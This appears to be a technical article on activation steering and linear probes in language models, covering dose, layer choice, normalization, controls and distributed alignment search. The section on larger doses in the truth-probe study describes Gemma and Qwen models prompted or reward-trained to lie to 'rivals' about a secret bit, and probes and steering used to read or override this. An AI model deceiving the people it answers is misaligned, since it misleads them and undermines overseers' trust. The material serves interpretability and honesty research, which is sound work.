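| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

As steering strength increases, the probability of "happy" first rises and then falls, even though the word belongs to the target concept. The probability of the concept as a whole keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. An analyst who measured only "happy" at one large steering strength would therefore conclude that steering had failed or backfired.

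They also prove that steering a perfectly trained model makes its predictions worse overall, since those predictions were already as good as possible. For small α, the cross-entropy loss rises by about ½Vα², where V is the average variance of M across prompts. Real models aren't perfectly trained, and the vectors in the mathematics study raised accuracy substantially.

For real transformers, which do have normalization, they prove what happens at very large doses. The stream before the final normalization is

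h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is everything the later layers add in response to the push. Those layers work on normalized inputs, so R(α) can't grow without limit. As α increases, αv eventually dominates, and the logits approach those of v alone. The prompt no longer affects the output.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 language models, with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, and 12 concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. As steering strength increased, most of the concept words they tracked became more likely and then less likely, while a few kept rising. On a million tokens of web text, the loss formed a U shape around zero steering and levelled off at large strengths in both directions, as the theory predicts.

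The S-shaped curve for whole concepts appeared in most cases, but less reliably for early layers and for harder concepts such as lying. One curve dipped in the middle because the AI judge had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter judging prompt mostly fixed this. The judge also counted any reply with a single related word as expressing the concept, even if the reply made no sense, so a high score from a large intervention is weak evidence of useful control.

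The simplified model also assumes that the steering vector changes the logits directly. The model can explain why a vector fails at the wrong strength, but not why one would fail at every strength.

### Larger doses in the truth-probe study

The null result in *The Truth Was Never Gone* came from interventions of at most 8.6% of the typical activation length. The study also tried much larger interventions, with mixed results.

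Its models play a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and lie about it to a rival. A probe fitted to conversations with both allies and rivals could read the true bit perfectly in conversations with rivals. A second probe was fitted only to conversations with allies, where the true bit and the required answer are always the same. In late layers, its readings in conversations with rivals were often almost exactly backwards.

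The table shows how much steering along each probe's weights changed the share of truthful answers to rivals when the secret bit was 1. The Gemma model was prompted to deceive rivals, while the Qwen model had learned to do so through rewards.

| Model and layer | Probe fitted to both | Probe fitted to allies only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 24 | From 0 to 1 | From 0 to 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 32 | From 0.365 to 0.524 | From 0.161 to 0.929 |
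| Gemma-2-9B, layer 40 | Almost no change | At most 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, layer 32 | 0 at a dose of 109%, 0.569 at 218% | 1 at a dose of 109% |

Complete control at layer 24 required doses of 92% or more. The same push made every answer true when the bit was 1 and false when it was 0. The push therefore controlled which bit the model reported, and this result doesn't show that the model became more honest.

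At layer 32 of the Gemma model, the small doses probably had effects too small to detect. A dose of 69% along the direction of the better probe raised the share of truthful answers for bit 1 from 0.419 to 0.524. If the effect is proportional to the normalized push, a dose of 8.6% would raise that share by about 0.016, or about 0.008 across both values of the bit. With 1,000 trials the standard error is about 0.013, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect that small. At 137% the share fell back to 0.431. At that dose the rest of the activation had shrunk to about 59% of its normal size, so the push may have started to damage the computation.

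Dose alone doesn't explain the other failures. A second version of Gemma, trained with rewards to lie to rivals every time, gave at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000 at doses up to 135% along the better probe's direction. Its answers may have been saturated, since the Qwen model, which lied just as reliably in this test, needed a dose of 218%. Layer 40 hardly responded to either direction, even though the researchers scaled the doses to its longer activations. Steering at this layer, the third from last, may have come too late.

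### When normalization is to blame

An analyst can test for a normalization effect without generating any text. The test is to compute

norm(h + αv) − norm(h)

with the next layer's own formula and gains, and repeat it for later layers. If the difference is close to zero even when the push is as long as the activation, normalization is blocking the push. That can happen if v lies along the all-ones direction in a LayerNorm model, along the activation itself, or in coordinates with very small gains. A larger dose won't help with the first two, unless it is large enough to reverse the activation.

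In most other cases, normalization only determines how large the intervention has to be. The remedy is to try a range of relative sizes, from a few percent up to the point where the output stops depending on the prompt. If the normalized activation changes substantially and the output still doesn't, something other than normalization is causing the failure.

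## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

Suppose an analyst steers along a probe's weights at one layer and token, with a modest relative dose, and the output does not change. The explanations for this failure predict different results when the analyst varies the experiment. These are the predictions for four changes to the steering:

| Explanation | Difference of means, same length | Larger relative dose | Other layers | Several layers at once |
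|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | Works | Little change | Probe weights fail at most layers | Little change |
| Variable not used | No effect | No effect until the text breaks down | No effect anywhere | No effect |
| Redundant copies | Works if all copies are at this layer and token | Works if the readout adds the copies up | Works before the network makes the copies | May help |
| Later compensation | Partial effect | Effect grows | Better at later layers | Clearly better |
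| Nonlinear readout | Opposite effects on different inputs | Sudden effect past a threshold | Varies | Opposite effects remain |
| Wrong layer or token | No effect | No effect | Works at some layers | Works if they include the right one |
| Normalization, or too small a push | No effect | Usually works | Works where activations are shorter, if the raw push is fixed | Helps, because the pushes add up |

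Four further tests measure what happens inside the network:

| Explanation | Reading the variable at later layers | New probe after ablation | Dot product with the gradient, input by input | Interchange of the whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | Later probes barely respond | Succeeds | Near zero for the probe's weights, larger for the pattern | Works |
| Variable not used | The change persists without affecting the output | Either result | Near zero for both | No effect if the inputs differ only in this variable |
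| Redundant copies | Other copies keep the old value | Succeeds | Small, with the same sign | Works if it covers every copy |
| Later compensation | The change shrinks faster than dilution explains | Fails here, may succeed later | Large for the next layer, small for the output | Partial effect |
| Nonlinear readout | The change persists | Either result | Large with mixed signs, or near zero on a plateau | Works |
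| Wrong layer or token | The change never reaches the output token | Either result | Near zero here, large elsewhere | Fails here, works elsewhere |
| Normalization, or too small a push | The change is tiny after normalization | Either result | Small, with the same sign | Works |

Refitting a probe is the least effective experiment for telling the explanations apart. Jiang found in *Refit the Probe* that a new probe usually succeeds, so the analyst also has to record how ablation affects the output.

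### A failed experiment, test by test

Suppose a 32-layer language model reads a note such as "The vase arrived in pieces" and has to say whether the shop owes a refund. The score is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", which is 4.0 higher on average for damaged goods than for intact ones. A probe at the full stop after layer 20 tells the two apart 97% of the time, but steering along its weights at a relative dose of 5% leaves the score unchanged. The analyst runs the eight tests in order (all the numbers are invented):

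| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, 5% dose, layer 20 | Score rises by 0.1 | The probe's weights are not the only problem |
| The same vector at up to 80% | At most 0.2 before replies turn to gibberish | Nor is the size of the push |
| Difference of means refitted at each layer, 20% dose | 2.5 at layer 12, nothing after layer 17 | Layer 20 was too late |
| Layers 10 to 14 together, same total dose | 2.6 | Later layers undo little of the push |
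| Probe at the last token after layer 20, while steering at layer 12 | Reading moves 63% of the way to "damaged" | The shortfall arises before layer 20 |
| Ablation at the full stop after layer 12, then new probes | Chance at the full stop, 95% at "pieces" | Another token holds a copy |
| Dot product with the gradient at layer 12 | Positive on 97% of inputs | The effect rarely reverses between inputs |
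| Whole-activation interchange at layer 12 | 2.7 at the full stop, 3.9 with the earlier words included | The vector captures nearly everything the full stop contributes |

The analyst then tries the probe's weights again, this time at layer 12, where they raise the score by only 0.3. So the original experiment used both the wrong direction and the wrong layer, and correcting either one alone would have produced another null result. Because the tables above cover only cases with a single cause, it is worth sweeping the layers with more than one direction.

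Running the whole-activation interchange first would have shortened the search, because it shows which layers and tokens can change the answer at all.

### Controls for a null result

A null result means little unless the same setup can produce a positive one. A positive control tests this by applying an intervention that should change the output, using the same code and scoring. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) show why this matters in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B logic puzzles with several candidate answers and fitted probes just before its reasoning first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time. Another identified the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

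To find out whether such signals control the model, they steered at layer 20 along the gradient of a probe's score, at a relative dose of 40%. As a positive control, they steered towards a different candidate at the point where the model writes its answer. The control failed, changing none of 400 answers. Steering at other points changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases, so the code was having some effect. They had decided in advance that a failed control would make the experiment uninterpretable, so they drew no causal conclusion.

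That was the right decision, although a different control would have been more informative. Theirs relied on the probe's own gradient, so it could have failed simply because that was a poor direction to add. Interchange of the whole activation doesn't depend on a probe. Han and colleagues tried it afterwards, replacing the activation just before one candidate's name with an activation from elsewhere in the same text:

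| Replacement activation | Model names the intended candidate | Model names the original candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.8% |
| From just before the intended candidate's name | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| From a random position | 8.6% | 52.4% |
| From another mention of the original candidate | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Noise of matched size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

Activations from random positions displaced the original candidate almost half the time but rarely produced the intended one, so counting any change as a success would have greatly overstated their effectiveness. Han and colleagues call this experiment exploratory and say its success is largely expected, since an activation just before a word must contain the information the model uses to produce it.

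A probe that finds nothing also needs a positive control, to show that it could have detected a signal. Han and colleagues' original probe was 22.1% accurate. They then added the right answer's vector to the activations and refitted the probe. Its accuracy was 97.5% with the vector at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 24.9% at a thirtieth. The original result is therefore evidence against a signal of that form at full strength, but the model could still encode the answer more weakly or in another way.

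Steering with random directions of the same length as the probe's direction shows how much any change of that size affects the output. If neither the random directions nor the probe's direction has an effect, the steering may be too weak. If the random directions change the output a lot, they may hide a real effect of the probe's direction. The analyst can check fluency to decide how far to raise the steering strength. A null result is most convincing when it holds at every strength up to the point where the replies start to degrade.

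### Did the intervention change the variable?

An intervention may also fail to change its target, or may change other variables as well. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both problems in BERT, using probes trained on separate data to check the interventions. BERT had to choose the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The interventions were meant to change the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", without changing that of the noun nearest the verb, "keys".

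Completeness is how closely the checking probe's output for the target matches the intended value. Selectivity is how little the output for the other variable changes. Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean. The table gives results for the last layer, at each method's most reliable setting:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the activation across the boundaries of linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
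| Adjust it until a nonlinear probe changes its answer (three versions) | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.37 to 0.40 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| Repeatedly fit linear probes and ablate their directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Ablate a subspace chosen to defeat linear probes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger settings generally raised completeness but lowered selectivity. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and the linear push was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. More reliable interventions also tended to change BERT's verb predictions more.

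The low completeness of ablation suggests that a null result from ablation is weaker evidence than it looks. But the measurement may understate how complete ablation is. A perfect score requires the checking probe to assign equal probability to singular and plural, and the probe was trained only on activations that have grammatical number. Canby and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

An intervention can score high on completeness even when its direction is wrong, because the probe used to check it may rely on much the same filter as the probe used to build it. A push along an output-null filter could then score 1.00 on completeness without affecting the network's answer.

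### The same measurement in 17 models

The choice of dose and layer can make some models seem easier to steer than others. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They computed directions for concepts such as Paris by subtracting the mean activation on neutral sentences. With unscaled vectors, a fixed layer and a score based on the first token, steering seemed to work better as Qwen3 models got larger. But the vectors ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size, so each model received a different relative dose.

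They then scaled the doses, used some concepts to choose the layer and dose, and tested on others. A concept passed if its direction favoured its own words over those of a matched concept (such as Tokyo), the matched concept's direction did the reverse, and random directions did neither.

| Parameters in the Qwen3 model | Passed at a fixed layer and dose | Passed at a chosen layer and dose |
|---|---|---|
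| 0.6 billion | 50% | 71% |
| 1.7 billion | 88% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 25% | 79% |
| 8 billion | 50% | 79% |
| 14 billion | 25% | 75% |

The two columns come from different procedures, so the exact differences between them mean little. But an analyst who tried only the fixed setting could easily have recorded a failure for a concept that steers well at other settings. Every model did best at 80% of its depth, but the search tried only three depths and 80% was the deepest, so the best depth may be later.

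The evidence that steerability doesn't grow with size is weaker. The estimated effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of parameters, with an interval from −0.11 to +0.73, so a moderate increase is still possible. Wu, Zhao and Chen also conclude that correcting any one of the measurement choices removes the trend. But their test used fewer prompts per concept, and one of its intervals ran from −2.87 to +4.05, which is too wide to show that the correction removed the trend.

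The audit also found a gap between decoding and steering in single neurons. Holding the neurons most selective for a concept at a high value degraded the text without making it mention the concept, whereas a direction across the whole activation did steer the output. The neurons' selectivity fell by more than half on new examples.

### Training a direction on its effects

An analyst who suspects the direction can search for a better one. Distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trains a direction or subspace so that interchange along it has the intended effect:

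1. Run the network on two inputs and rotate both activations with a matrix R.
2. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of one activation with those of the other.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with the one that should follow if the variable had taken the other input's value, and adjust R to reduce the error.

The network's own weights stay fixed. Interchange accuracy is the share of pairs in which the output is the predicted one.

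In their simplest example, a network receives two numbers, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" only if both are 1. Its activation is the input rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "yes" if the two coordinates add up to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives the activation (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Changing the first number to 1 should change the answer to "yes":

| Interchange | New activation | Sum | Answer |
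|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only | (0.60, 0.94) | 1.54 | No |
| Along (0.94, 0.34) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | Yes |

The network uses the first number, but no single coordinate holds it. In a small trained network that compared pairs of objects, the search reached an interchange accuracy of 100% for the two relations the task requires, while a brute-force search through groups of neurons reached 60%. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method so that training also determines how many coordinates to replace.

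A perfect score doesn't show which variable a subspace encodes. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A further search split this subspace almost perfectly into parts that encode the identity of each word.

They also tried the method on untrained networks that performed at chance. It failed in small networks, which they take as evidence that it can't build new behaviour out of random structure. But interchange accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. With enough dimensions to search, the method can apparently find directions that work in a network that has never learned the task.

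If a trained direction steers the network where the probe's weights failed to, as in *Pretty Linear Liars*, the probe's direction was probably the problem. The analyst needs more evidence to show that the network ordinarily uses the trained direction.

### Success through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues illustrate their disconnected and dormant directions with a three-number network. For an input x the activation is (x, 0, x), and the readout weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output equals x. The first coordinate is disconnected, because its weight is zero, and the second is dormant, because its value is always zero. Here is what happens when an analyst interchanges values from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

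| Interchange along | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both interchanges produce the intended output, but in ordinary operation the signal passes only through the third coordinate.

They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The variable was which name came first. They trained one direction inside a feedforward layer and another in the residual stream just after it, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. A figure above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

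| What they interchanged | Preference lost | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden activation of the feedforward layer | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in that activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that the layer's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole feedforward activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but replacing only its component along one trained direction removed almost half of that preference. Training found an even more effective direction when the layer's weights were replaced with random ones. The residual stream direction looks much more trustworthy. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient for the attention heads that later pick the name, so it was close to the direction those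 heads read from.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, reproduced the main contrast. Interchange accuracy was about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feedforward layer. They reject the word "illusion" and interpret the 4% as the search failing to find the variable. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this job, so a component that removes half of the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

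The reply also objects to testing a direction by dropping the part that later weights ignore. Activations naturally vary along ignored directions, so even a faithful direction will usually have an ignored part. In the three-number network, the part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the readout is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Interchange along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the intended change, so the test would reject the direction that the network uses.

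That calculation leaves the vector at its reduced length of 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescaled such vectors to length 1. Wu, Geiger and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but here it does the opposite, and the rescaled vector produces the full 5. The misleading direction also produces 5 under this test. The network has one output, so its readout depends on only one direction, and both candidates reduce to it. The three-number network therefore can't show whether the test works.

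The warning doesn't depend on that test. The failure of the whole-activation interchange and the success with random weights suggest that the feedforward direction worked through a route the network doesn't normally use. That direction would also have failed the reply's own standard, which is high interchange accuracy on new examples. The reply fairly criticizes a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

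Steering can activate hidden units that the original inputs don't, even when the analyst hasn't trained the direction. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) constructed a network with three hidden units and gave it two inputs from each of two classes, A and B. Adding the difference of means moves both B inputs into class A, one by activating a unit that members of A normally activate and the other by activating a unit that is silent for all four original inputs.

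Grant and colleagues also found that difference-of-means interventions, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search all produced activations outside the natural range in real models. Some of these departures are harmless, such as those along output-null directions. They added a penalty to distributed alignment search to pull the altered activation towards natural ones with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the departure without lowering interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task, directions that caused larger departures also transferred less well to new classes. As an easier check, they suggest recording which units are active in ordinary runs and seeing whether steering activates any others.
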